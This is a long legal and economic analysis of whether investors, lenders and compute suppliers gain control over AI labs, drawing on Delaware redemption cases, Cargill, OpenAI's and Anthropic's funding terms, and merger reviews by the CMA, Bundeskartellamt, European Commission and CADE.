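The companies' technology agreement also contained consent provisions, which seem to have been closer to vetoes over strategy. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, though the other company apparently built its own product on OpenAI's API. Apple also approached OpenAI about adding ChatGPT to its devices, and that deal went ahead. The CMA thought Microsoft had been content with it. Microsoft's consent rights also did not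 stop OpenAI from competing with it. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said was aimed at Microsoft's own business customers.

In March 2025 the CMA was still unsure when the restructuring would happen or how large Microsoft's stake would be. Microsoft consented to the restructuring that October. At the same time, the companies agreed that Microsoft would hold a 27% stake and get a longer licence, that OpenAI would make a new Azure commitment, and that Microsoft's right of first refusal over new compute would end.

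An investor protection should secure something like Microsoft's stake. OpenAI was replacing Microsoft's capped claim on its profits with ordinary stock, and Microsoft had good reason to insist on a fair exchange. The Azure purchases and the longer licence benefit Microsoft as a supplier and a seller of software. If Microsoft made them a condition of its consent, it used an investor's veto to win commercial terms. But the companies settled everything in one negotiation, and Microsoft made concessions too, so the published terms are not enough to tell what OpenAI gave up for Microsoft's consent.

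OpenAI had more choice than Basho. It had already raised money from other investors and arranged credit with banks, and it could have kept its existing structure, although that would have made it harder to raise money on ordinary terms. Microsoft could therefore delay or prevent one important change, but it could not make itself OpenAI's only source of funds. This fits the CMA's overall finding that Microsoft had a high degree of influence but not control.

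### The budget veto in the invented case

The investor in the opening example can veto a budget, which the EU lists as a strategic decision. If the founders' and employees' shares are scattered enough, only the investor can block a budget. If one founder holds most of the shares, the founder and the investor must agree on the budget, which suggests joint control.

The investor has no shares, so the veto must meet the Commission's strict conditions for control by contract alone, including a long term. If the veto ends when the lab repays the $5 billion, it may last only two years and would probably not count as control. If it lasts ten years and nothing in the contract breaks a deadlock, the case that the investor has control is much stronger, especially since officials can also consider the option and the repayment right.

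The terms for a deadlock matter because they determine what the lab loses if it refuses the investor's demands. Suppose the lab spent $2 billion this year and wants to spend $4 billion next year, mainly on compute. The investor says it will approve the budget if the lab spends $1.5 billion of the increase on the investor's cloud. If this year's budget rolls over, the lab can refuse and continue at $2 billion, although it may fall behind its competitors. If the lab may spend nothing without an approved budget, it cannot pay its staff in January and will probably accept. If an independent expert settles disputes, the investor has little leverage.

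In the UK, the budget veto would probably give the investor material influence but not, by itself, factual control, because the CMA treats a veto as a way to influence a company's policy, not to determine it. Under the US premerger rules, the veto does not count toward control.

Under Delaware law, the investor is not a controlling stockholder, because it has no votes and cannot name directors. Under the older approach in *Basho*, its status would have depended on whether it used the veto, along with other pressure, to force the lab into a deal. An investor could force a deal more easily if it could also demand the return of $5 billion that the lab had already spent.

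## Whether a right to be repaid counts as control

A right to be repaid gives its holder no say in how a company spends its money. If the company has the cash or can borrow it, it pays and carries on as before. But if it has spent the money and cannot replace it, it must ask the holder for more time, and the holder can set conditions for agreeing, such as a board seat, a new contract or a different chief executive.

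A company that can't repay an investor from its own cash often can't raise the money from a new one. Suppose a lab owes an early investor $300 million in June and has $50 million in the bank, and its business is worth $250 million. If a new investor put in the missing $250 million, all of it would go to the early investor, and the new investor would need every share in the lab just to break even. If the business were worth $2 billion, the same $250 million would buy only 12.5% of the lab, and the founders could probably raise it.

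The legal form of the claim also matters. A lender can sue for an overdue loan and push the company into bankruptcy. A stockholder who can make the company buy back their shares ranks behind the lenders, and Delaware law limits what the company may pay for them.

### ThoughtWorks and the limit on redemption

In 2000, investment funds paid $26.6 million for preferred stock in ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy. If the company had not gone public within five years, the funds could make it buy the stock back. Both sides expected an IPO within a year or two, but the dot-com crash prevented it. With unpaid 9% dividends added, redeeming all the stock would have cost about $43 million by 2005. ThoughtWorks' bankers approached 45 potential lenders, and the largest offer was $20 million. The company offered the funds $12.8 million for all their stock, and they refused.

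The charter allowed redemption only out of "funds legally available". From 2006 the board worked out each quarter how much it could pay without endangering the company. Over sixteen quarters it redeemed $4.1 million of stock, about $1 million a year. By the end, the dividend was adding roughly $6 million a year to the claim. The investment funds sued for $66.9 million. Their expert estimated that ThoughtWorks had a surplus, meaning net assets above the par value of its stock, of $68 million to $137 million, and they argued that a company with a surplus has funds legally available.

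In *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc* (2010), Vice Chancellor Laster rejected the argument that a company's surplus is the same as the money it has available to redeem shares. Surplus measures what a company is worth, and a consultancy whose staff and clients are worth $100 million may have only $2 million in the bank. He also relied on decisions going back to the nineteenth century that forbid a company to redeem shares if the payment would make it insolvent. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 2011. Justia's *SV Investment Partners, LLC, et al. v. Thoughtworks, Inc* (2011) explains that the investment funds had failed to show available money even under their own definition.

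The right still put some pressure on ThoughtWorks, which spent years looking for money to satisfy it. In March 2010 a lender agreed to provide up to $25 million, close to the original investment, for redemption if all the holders gave up their stock. The funds declined the offer, but they could not make the board sell the business or stop hiring. The board decided every quarter how much the company could spare for redemption.

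### ODN Holding and a strategy of saving cash

Oak Hill, a private equity firm, paid $150 million in 2008 for preferred stock in ODN Holding, whose subsidiary Oversee.net earned most of its revenue from advertisements on unused web addresses. Oak Hill could demand its money back starting in February 2013, but only out of legally available funds. In 2009 it also paid $32 million for 53.7% of the common stock, which let it appoint five of the seven directors.

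Oak Hill's partners decided in 2010 that they wanted cash from the investment soon, partly to help them raise their next fund. In 2011 they removed the chief executive and ordered deep cuts. ODN sold two of its four businesses in January 2012 and kept the proceeds, and it ended that year with $51.5 million. In 2013 it paid Oak Hill $45 million. In 2014 it sold the web-address business, which had once brought in about 80% of its revenue, for $40 million and spent it all on a second redemption. It then sold off most of the rest in pieces.

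The unpaid part of the claim also kept ODN from borrowing. After the first redemption, Oak Hill was still owed $105 million. It agreed to wait, but could end that agreement at thirty days' notice. An unpaid investor can therefore cut a company off from other lenders without vetoing anything.

Frederick Hsu, a founder of the business, sued on behalf of the common stockholders. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *The Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corp* (2017), the court dismissed the claims that the redemptions were unlawful but allowed the claims of favouring Oak Hill to proceed. Potter Anderson's *Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corp* stresses that the company's contractual duty to redeem did not defeat those claims. Directors bound by a contract can still be disloyal if they reshape the whole business to increase the payment. Weil's *Summary and Key Takeways from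 Frederic Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding* (2020) notes that the court paid particular attention to executives' bonuses, which depended on how much cash went to Oak Hill.

After a ten-day trial, Laster found in *The Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. Oak Hill Capital Partners III, L.P.* (2020) that Oak Hill had caused ODN to save cash so that Oak Hill could collect it. He dated Oak Hill's control to the purchase of the common stock in 2009, more than a year after it acquired its redemption right, and did not treat that right as the source of control. The redemption right gave Oak Hill a reason to change ODN's strategy, but it was able to do so because of its votes. If independent directors had chosen to save the cash, he wrote, the business judgment rule would have protected them.

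Because a controlling stockholder had driven the decision for its own benefit, the defendants had to prove that the decision was entirely fair. Their process was poor. Three special committees considered the redemptions and a sale, but none decided whether to save the cash in the first place. The committees also relied on executives whose bonuses would start once Oak Hill had received $75 million.

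The defendants won because the common stock would have been worthless anyway. At the end of 2013 ODN's assets other than cash were worth at most $52.7 million, and Oak Hill's preferred stock had first claim on $150 million. To close the $97.3 million gap, ODN would have needed to earn 83% a year from mid-2011 on whatever it reinvested. Businesses like the ones it might have bought returned between minus 31% and 4%. Google had cut ODN's share of advertising revenue and was changing its search engine in ways that drew visitors away from sites like ODN's. Oak Hill also owned most of the common stock and would have gained if it had recovered.

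This defence suits an investor in a shrinking business. If a fund made a fast-growing lab save its cash instead of training its next model, the common stockholders could point to what the money would have earned, and the fund would have much more trouble proving it had acted fairly.

Oak Hill could force a sale of the whole company if ODN failed to redeem at least half of the preferred stock by December 2013, a right the ThoughtWorks funds apparently lacked. A board that reinvested its cash and paid out a little each quarter, as ThoughtWorks did, would have exposed the company to a forced sale. The phrase "funds legally available" therefore protects a company much less if the investor can force a sale when the money runs short.

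### Canada's rule on other holders' shares

Canadian tax law counts one kind of redemption right as control, but not the kind Oak Hill held. Under the Income Tax Act's rules on related persons, someone who can make a company redeem or cancel other people's shares is treated as if the company had already done so. Suppose a fund owns 30 of a company's 100 voting shares, a founder owns 45, and a contract lets the fund require the company to buy out the founder. The tax authorities leave out the founder's 45 shares, so the fund has 30 of 55, or about 55%, and therefore control.

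The rule follows the same logic as the Canadian rule on options, because a holder can reach a majority either by adding to its own shares or by removing someone else's. It covers rights that the holder cannot use until later or that depend on some event, so it would probably apply even if the company could not afford the purchase today. It does not count a holder's right to have its own shares bought back, which would reduce the holder's votes.

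### Lenders who take over decisions

Lenders have no votes in the companies they lend to, and most want only to be repaid. American courts have nevertheless held some lenders responsible for a borrower's debts after the lenders began to run its business. In *Jenson Farms v. Cargill*, decided by the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1981, 86 farmers had delivered grain to Warren, the company that Cargill financed, and had not been paid. They sued Cargill, arguing that Warren had acted as its agent.

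The court listed nine facts that together showed control. Cargill constantly made recommendations to Warren, criticised its finances and its officers' salaries, and could enter its premises to audit it. Cargill's staff had concluded that Warren needed "strong paternal guidance". Cargill also financed all of Warren's grain purchases and operating costs and could stop doing so. The court accepted that many of these facts appear in ordinary loans and that a lender does not become responsible merely by vetoing large purchases. A lender becomes responsible when it takes over management of the business, whatever the contract calls the relationship.

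The court also considered why Cargill had lent the money, and found that it wanted to secure a supply of grain rather than to profit as a lender. A cloud company that finances a lab in order to sell it compute has a similarly mixed motive. However, Cargill lost because of years of interference, and nobody has shown that Amazon, Google or Microsoft interfered with a lab in that way.

Evidence from ordinary loans suggests that lenders often influence companies well short of this line. Most business loans contain covenants, such as a promise to keep debt below four times annual earnings. If the company breaks one, the lender can usually demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. Lenders seldom do, because they can ask for something in return for waiting.

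In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012), Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi measured what happens after a company breaches a loan covenant. They searched the securities filings of nonfinancial American companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that 10% to 20% of them reported a breach each year. They compared these companies with others that reported no breach, adjusting for the financial ratios that lenders use in covenants so that weak results alone would not explain any difference.

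After a breach, companies immediately cut acquisitions and capital spending, sharply reduced their debt and payments to shareholders, and replaced their chief executives more often. New loan terms, agreed at about the same time, restricted them further. Profits and share prices then improved on average. In an earlier paper, the same economists found that 32% of a large sample of bank loans to public companies directly limited capital spending. For an AI lab, such a limit would restrict compute.

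A company that breaches a covenant is usually in trouble, so some of the companies would have cut back without any pressure, and statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for this. The improvement in performance also may not carry over to AI partnerships. A bank gains when its borrower becomes able to repay, but a cloud company that competes with its borrower may prefer to keep it dependent.

### The conditions on OpenAI's money

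OpenAI's recent investors used conditions of this kind. When the company raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, investors received interests that would convert into ordinary stock only if it restructured. According to press reports at the time, investors could ask for their money back or renegotiate the price if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

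These terms put two kinds of pressure on OpenAI. It could spend the $6.6 billion immediately, so having to return it would have resembled repaying a loan. It did not yet have SoftBank's last $20 billion, so losing that would have meant finding another source or spending less. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites press reports of audited accounts that give OpenAI an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion. The $20 billion that depended on SoftBank's condition would have covered more than eleven months of losses at that rate.

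OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. That timing suggests the conditions mattered, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to restructure. The press had reported its plans before the October 2024 round closed, so the investors probably attached a deadline to something OpenAI already meant to do. The cap on returns made it hard to raise money on ordinary terms, while competitors such as Anthropic could sell ordinary equity. Even without SoftBank's demands, OpenAI would have needed to raise tens of billions of dollars.

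Public officials seem to have influenced the form of the restructuring more than the investors did. OpenAI first proposed that its non-profit give up control of the business. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said that the non-profit would keep control. SoftBank still paid the rest of its money. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, which SoftBank could not secure by setting a deadline.

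Most likely, OpenAI's need for capital set the direction, the attorneys general limited the result, and the funding conditions set the timetable and made it very expensive to turn back. This is a judgement, because nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have taken without the deadlines.

The conditions probably did not amount to control in law. They concerned a single change, from a capped claim to ordinary stock, and ended once OpenAI made it. Control under EU merger law involves lasting power over budgets, plans and managers. The demand for ordinary stock also resembles an investor protection, although OpenAI had to reorganise the whole company to meet it.

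### The conditions on Anthropic's money

Amazon and Google attached conditions to most of what they promised Anthropic in 2026. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its commitment to revenue targets, but the public copy of the contract omits those targets.

Amazon's condition is different because Amazon itself has to meet it. According to capefearadvisors' summary of Amazon's quarterly report, a credit facility becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon reaches milestones for delivering compute. Anthropic can draw on it until thirty months after its public listing. In return, Amazon gets convertible notes or, after a listing or similar event, common stock. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future share sales.

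| Money | Condition | Who must meet it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.6 billion for OpenAI (October 2024) | Restructuring within two years | OpenAI | Investors may reclaim the money or renegotiate |
| Last $20 billion of SoftBank's commitment to OpenAI (March 2025) | Restructuring by the end of 2025 | OpenAI | The money does not arrive |
| $30 billion from Google for Anthropic (April 2026) | Revenue targets, if Google sets them | Anthropic | Google need not pay |
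| Up to $20 billion from Amazon for Anthropic (2026) | Delivery of compute | Amazon | The credit does not open |

A revenue target could affect how Anthropic runs its business. Suppose Google had to pay Anthropic $5 billion if Anthropic's sales reached a certain level by June, and in March Anthropic was deciding whether to test a new model for three more months before releasing it. If it delayed, Anthropic might lose the payment as well as the sales. Google would have no vote on the release, but its money would give Anthropic a reason to release early. Outsiders can't tell how strong this incentive is without seeing the targets, and a company that Anthropic hopes to impress with its growth would reward early sales even without a target.

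Amazon's condition gives Anthropic less reason to change its behaviour, though it gives Amazon some power over timing. If Amazon were slow to build data centres, Anthropic would wait for both the compute and the credit.

Anthropic's cash is the best reason to doubt that either condition gives much power. At the end of June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The conditional money from Google and Amazon, up to $50 billion, is less than two-fifths of that total. Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was only $693 million. It could miss every target and still pay its staff and suppliers, although its minimum cloud commitments exceed its cash and it will want cheap capital for years.

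Broadcom's notes are a claim to repayment rather than conditional funding, and the amount owed grows over time. If Anthropic had issued all $42 billion of the notes, a year's interest at 9%, compounded quarterly, would add about $3.9 billion to the debt. Notes issued during a breach period carry 13% interest, so $5 billion of them would cost about $200 million more a year. The extra interest gives Anthropic a reason to avoid a breach, but at its present size it would not need to offer Broadcom a say in its business.

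### The $5 billion claim in the invented case

The investor in the opening example holds no shares, so its right to demand $5 billion after two years is a debt. The limit that protected ThoughtWorks applies to stock redemptions, so it would not help the lab. If the lab cannot pay when the money is due, the investor can sue, and the lab may have to seek bankruptcy protection.

The investor's power over the lab depends mostly on what the lab is worth when the claim falls due. Suppose the business is worth $25 billion, or $20 billion after subtracting the $5 billion it owes the investor. The lab could sell new shares for $5 billion, which would give the buyers 20%, and repay the investor in full. Suppose instead that a competitor has released a better model and the business is worth $4 billion. No outsider would supply the $5 billion, and the investor could offer two more years to pay in exchange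 for a new chief executive and a ten-year contract to use the investor's cloud.

The budget veto makes this more dangerous. A plan to repay the debt would normally include new borrowing or lower spending, and both would appear in the budget. The investor could demand repayment and veto the budget that would fund it. If the contract let the investor pay for its option by cancelling the debt, the investor could then take 60% of the votes without spending more cash.

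| Rule | Does the $5 billion claim count as control? |
|---|---|
| EU merger law | Not by itself; officials may weigh it with the option and the veto if the lab depends on the investor and cannot repay |
| UK merger law | It is evidence of material influence, and could support factual control if the lab cannot refuse the investor |
| Delaware corporate law | No; the claim carries no votes and no right to name directors |
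| US premerger reporting | No |
| US transfer pricing | Only if the investor in reality decides how the two companies trade |
| Canadian rules on related persons | No; it does not reach other holders' shares, though the option already counts |
| Agency law, as in *Cargill* | Only if the investor takes over the lab's decisions, in which case it may owe the lab's debts |

When the parties sign, a right to be repaid does not by itself amount to control under any of these rules. It becomes a strong reason to find control if the lab can neither repay nor refinance and the investor uses that to choose the lab's managers or set its budget. Merger officials may miss this change because a competitor's success or a fall in the market can cause it, with no new contract to draw their attention.

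The lab could remove much of the risk when it negotiates the deal. If it had the right to extend the debt for three years at 12%, the extension would cost $600 million a year, but the investor could no longer decide alone whether the lab got more time. Redeemable stock would protect the lab further, as long as the investor had no right to force a sale if the lab paid slowly.

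## Whether dependence on compute and licences counts as control

A cloud company can have power over a lab that owes it no money and has given it no vetoes. If a lab runs all its models on one provider's servers, and the provider has no spare capacity for the lab's next product, the lab can't launch it even if its directors approve. Competition officials in Britain, Germany and the EU have considered whether Microsoft's position as OpenAI's supplier, licensee and largest investor amounted to control.

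### When the EU treats dependence as control

The European Commission accepts that purely economic relationships can give one company factual control of another, but only in exceptional circumstances. For example, a very important long-term supply contract, or credit from a supplier or customer, can give decisive influence when combined with structural links such as a shareholding, as in *Sollac/Bamesa*. The links must also bring a lasting change. In *CCIE/GTE* (1992), the Commission found no control because the commercial agreements were temporary.

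The rule probably requires both kinds of link because a supplier's interest in making the sale limits its power. If a cloud company earns $3 billion a year from a lab, it would lose that revenue by cutting the lab off, and the lab can look for another supplier when the contract ends. Votes or a board seat give the supplier a say in the lab's decisions that doesn't depend on the contract.

If the investor in the opening example also signed a ten-year contract to supply all the lab's compute, the lab would depend on the investor for both money and compute. But the investor would still own no shares, and its veto over the lab's budget would be the closest thing to a structural link. The Commission would have a much stronger case for finding control if the investor also held 20% of the votes and a board seat.

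Two companies can also merge by contract while keeping separate legal identities, if they put themselves under a permanent single management. The Commission treats sharing revenue and covering each other's losses as evidence of this. Microsoft and OpenAI paid each other a share of revenue for years, but each kept its own management, so they did not meet this test.

### Why the CMA could review only a rise to factual control

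The UK's CMA had already decided twice not to investigate Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019, the CMA staff who look for unreported mergers did not think the deal merited an investigation. AI was at a much earlier stage, and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent the staff a briefing note about its new agreements with OpenAI. They again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft had probably had material influence since July 2019 and the new agreements had not changed its level of control.

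By the end of 2023, the CMA was years too late to review Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. It could act only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence to factual control over OpenAI's policy. Policy here means a company's behaviour in the market, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals.

Microsoft acknowledged in May 2024 that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The admission did little to weaken its position, because it meant that Microsoft had crossed the lower threshold for control five years earlier, and the CMA still had to prove that it had crossed the higher one. CMA staff had already reached the same view in February 2023, so the CMA did not depend on the admission.

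Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 led the CMA to look again at Microsoft's control over OpenAI. It suspected that Microsoft's part in his return showed greater control, and it worried that Microsoft could restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models. These rivals included other cloud companies and makers of office software.

The CMA invited comments on 8 December 2023, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). It did not formally launch the inquiry until 4 March 2025, and it announced its decision the next day. Nearly all of the fifteen months of work therefore took place before the formal inquiry, while the companies were still changing the contracts under examination.

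### Money, compute and licences

Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's governance, but the CMA also examined how the companies behaved. Their internal documents showed regular contact between Microsoft and OpenAI's senior managers. The CMA also found that Microsoft had at times used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, including once before the companies signed the 2023 agreements.

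This influence weakened in 2024. Microsoft gave up its board observer, and the non-profit's board grew from four members in December 2023 to ten by January 2025, of whom only Altman was also an OpenAI executive. In October 2024, outside investors and banks provided or promised about $10 billion, of which Thrive Capital invested more than $1 billion.

Microsoft could put more direct pressure on OpenAI through compute. OpenAI's need for compute grew quickly, and until January 2025 it could not buy from another cloud company without Microsoft's agreement. The CMA found that Microsoft's conduct as supplier had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and services and to work with companies that used other clouds.

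Pressure from a compute supplier can be hard to classify as control. Suppose a lab needs 50,000 chips to launch both a video product and a coding product, but its exclusive supplier can spare only 30,000. The lab's directors still choose which product to launch, so the supplier has not dictated the lab's strategy. But if the supplier sets a similar limit every quarter and also sells its own coding product, its capacity decisions could shape the lab's strategy more than a board seat would.

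The January 2025 changes reduced this pressure, but the CMA concluded that Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

The licence and the companies' consent provisions were a third source of influence. Early in the inquiry, both companies described to the CMA how the consent provisions worked, but the CMA later found many instances in their internal documents that appear to contradict this description. In the second half of 2024, for example, OpenAI decided not to pursue an opportunity that the CMA's published decision does not name.

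The CMA also found that OpenAI often acted independently, developing its own models and finding new investors. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would work with files from Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive, which Microsoft cited as a decision OpenAI had made without it.

The CMA found that Microsoft could exert "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership under merger law.

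### Altman's dismissal and return

In early November 2023 the non-profit's board consisted of three OpenAI executives (Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three independent directors (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). When the board dismissed Altman on 17 November, it also removed him and Brockman as directors.

Two days later Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI research lab there. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. When Altman returned to OpenAI, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it.

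The CMA judged that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". The board's decision to dismiss Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft. Afterwards Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI. Once the board had agreed in principle to take Altman back, Microsoft gave its views on the new directors through him, but the CMA found that Microsoft's role was not decisive.

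The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to resign more credible, because without it they would have had to find work elsewhere and the directors might have expected many of them to stay. But the offer would have had little effect if the staff had been content for Altman to leave, so Microsoft may have been necessary for his return but unable to bring it about alone.

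This finding seems right on the published facts. Microsoft learned that OpenAI's chief executive had been dismissed just before the public did, which would be unusual for a company that controlled OpenAI. However, the CMA withheld the sentence that follows its finding about the new board, so outsiders can't tell how close Microsoft came to choosing the directors.

### OpenAI's changing account

Microsoft admitted to more influence over OpenAI than OpenAI would concede. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor factual control. In May 2024, more than two weeks after Microsoft acknowledged material influence, OpenAI still stressed that it alone decided which models to build and how to divide its resources between research, safety and commercial work.

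OpenAI changed its account on 23 September 2024. It described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage.

In December 2023, a finding of control could have led regulators to interfere with OpenAI's main source of money and compute. But by September 2024, OpenAI was renegotiating with Microsoft, and a regulator concerned about Microsoft's power could help it. Neither account is reliable by itself, so the CMA was right to rely heavily on documents written before the companies knew that a regulator would read them.

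Outsiders can't repeat that check because the CMA withheld the names of the five inputs, most of the evidence about compute, and what Microsoft's managers discussed in an August 2023 strategy paper.

The omissions also probably make OpenAI look more independent in the public version than it did to the CMA. OpenAI's independent acts were mostly public events, such as product launches and new investments, so the CMA could describe them. Microsoft's influence appeared mostly in private messages and contract terms, and many of the passages about these are blank. The CMA still found no factual control after reading the full documents, but nobody outside the inquiry can tell how close the decision was.

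### The CMA's decisions on other AI partnerships

In its review *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA explains that a compute contract can make a lab so dependent on its supplier that the supplier gains material influence over the lab's commercial policy. The CMA looks at whether the contract is exclusive and whether it restricts the lab's commercial freedom, for example by limiting how the lab sells its technology. It takes the same approach to contracts for distributing models.

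Mistral did not come close to this. Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds convertible into less than 1% of the company at a valuation of about $2 billion. Mistral got most of its compute from other suppliers and also sold its models through Amazon's cloud, the data company Snowflake and its own platform. Microsoft had no veto, board seat or power to withhold consent.

Amazon's rights in Anthropic were more substantial. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on their partnership, Amazon could use Anthropic's models in its own services under a non-exclusive licence, and Anthropic had to consult it on significant business issues. Amazon also had a right to hear first about any potential change of control, and a set period in which to make a counteroffer.

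Competition Intelligence (2024), a blog that summarised the decision, reports that the CMA thought such consultation rights could in principle contribute to material influence. But the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies together did not have a 25% share of supply in any UK market.

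Two months later the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google held notes convertible into non-voting shares and, like Amazon, had consultation rights. Weil reports that the CMA focused on the fact that Google's compute and distribution contracts were not exclusive.

Some of Google's rights were in a side letter it first signed with Anthropic in October 2022. The CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, while it was examining Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, according to its *Summary of phase 1 decision* in the Google case. An authority that relies on companies to report their deals may not know about the contract terms that matter most.

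| Partnership | Main rights | Level of control found | Why the CMA closed the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral (May 2024) | €15 million of convertible bonds; non-exclusive compute and distribution | Less than material influence | No merger |
| Microsoft and Inflection (2024) | Inflection's staff and a licence to its technology | Acquisition of certain assets | Cleared on its merits |
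| Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024) | Non-exclusive licence; consultation; notice of a possible sale | Not decided | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' share of supply were too small |
| Google and Anthropic (November 2024) | Notes convertible into non-voting shares; non-exclusive compute and distribution; consultation | Less than material influence | No influence, and Anthropic's UK turnover was too small |
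| Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025) | Largest investment; partly exclusive compute; exclusive licence; consent provisions | High degree of material influence | No rise to factual control |

Drawing on these cases, *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises that a partner can gain material influence through commercial contracts without owning equity. The UK test is therefore broader than the EU one, which expects structural links. *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, by the news service MLex, argues that the dependency test is so vague that it casts suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer, and could discourage such deals.

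The results are more predictable than that criticism suggests. In the partnerships on which the CMA reached a view, it found influence when a lab had an exclusive supplier, but not when the lab could freely use others. The test still burdened companies such as Mistral, which had to answer questions about a stake of less than 1%.

### Germany, the EU and Brazil

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but could not require the companies to seek approval. According to its *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, Microsoft gained competitively significant influence in 2019, or at the latest in 2021. The value of the deal could have made it notifiable only if OpenAI also had substantial activities in Germany, which it did not have until 2023. The authority concluded that the companies' connection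 had not deepened since then in a way that mattered for competition, despite Microsoft's multi-billion-dollar investment in January 2023.

The Bundeskartellamt reached this decision on 23 September 2023, according to its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023). It published the summary two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so the decision took no account of his return. The authority promised to re-examine the case if Microsoft's influence grew and warned that the companies' cooperation still had to comply with ordinary competition law.

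The question might have arisen again in October 2025, when Microsoft's claim on capped profits became a shareholding of about 27%, above Germany's 25% threshold. Whether Microsoft newly crossed that threshold would depend partly on whether its earlier interest already counted as capital.

The European Commission announced in January 2024 that it was reviewing Microsoft's role in OpenAI. In April Bloomberg reported that the Commission had decided against a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover and Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction (Stolton (2024), in *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover*). The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is not publicly known how the Commission weighed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's compute.

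The most recent decisions come from Brazil's competition authority, CADE. On 13 May 2026 it dismissed its case on Microsoft and Mistral because Microsoft's stake was under 5% and gave it no control. It also dismissed a case on Google's deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, which involved a technology licence and the hiring of specialist staff. The commissioner in charge thought this deal deserved review, but considered the time that had passed and whether a late review would be proportionate. CADE said the dismissal did not mean similar deals would get automatic approval.

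CADE took a different view of Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection. It used its discretion over deals below the normal thresholds to order the companies to notify the arrangement within 30 days. MLex's *Brazil opens review of Microsoft–Inflection AI deal* (2026) reports that the review began in June. CADE also opened investigations into Google's deals with the AI companies Windsurf and Hume AI. MLex's *Google, Microsoft, Amazon AI deals don’t trigger gun jumping, Brazil report says* reports that CADE's investigators had separately concluded that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not require notification.

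The Bundeskartellamt had also called the Inflection arrangement a de facto takeover in November 2024, although the deal did not meet the national thresholds for review. Officials appear more willing to find a takeover when a start-up's staff and technology move to the larger company than when a lab stays in business but depends on a supplier. The start-up stops competing as it did before, while the lab may go on competing with its supplier, as OpenAI did.

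### Whether OpenAI's later choice of suppliers settles the question

The CMA gave particular weight to developments that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft. On 13 January 2025, Microsoft told the CMA that it was no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier in practice. The companies announced new compute terms on 21 January, six weeks before the CMA's decision.

Those terms are good evidence of Microsoft's power in March 2025 but weak evidence of its power in 2023, when OpenAI had to run all its models on Azure and did not yet have the outside money it raised in October 2024. The CMA found that Microsoft "does not currently exercise" factual control and therefore concluded that there had been no change of control. That doesn't follow if Microsoft gained control in 2023 and lost it in 2025.

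OpenAI also needed Microsoft's cooperation to find other suppliers, and could not build the Stargate data centres until Microsoft waived some of its rights. Needing this permission made OpenAI less independent than a lab that can leave its supplier freely. But Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for a large new Azure commitment, which looks like a bargain between two companies that each had something the other wanted.

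The best evidence that Microsoft did not control OpenAI in 2023 is the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft. OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft at the time, and choosing a chief executive is among the most important strategic decisions a company makes. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Enterprise that August to sell to Microsoft's own business customers. Both events happened before the companies loosened their contracts, so they don't have the weakness of the 2025 evidence.

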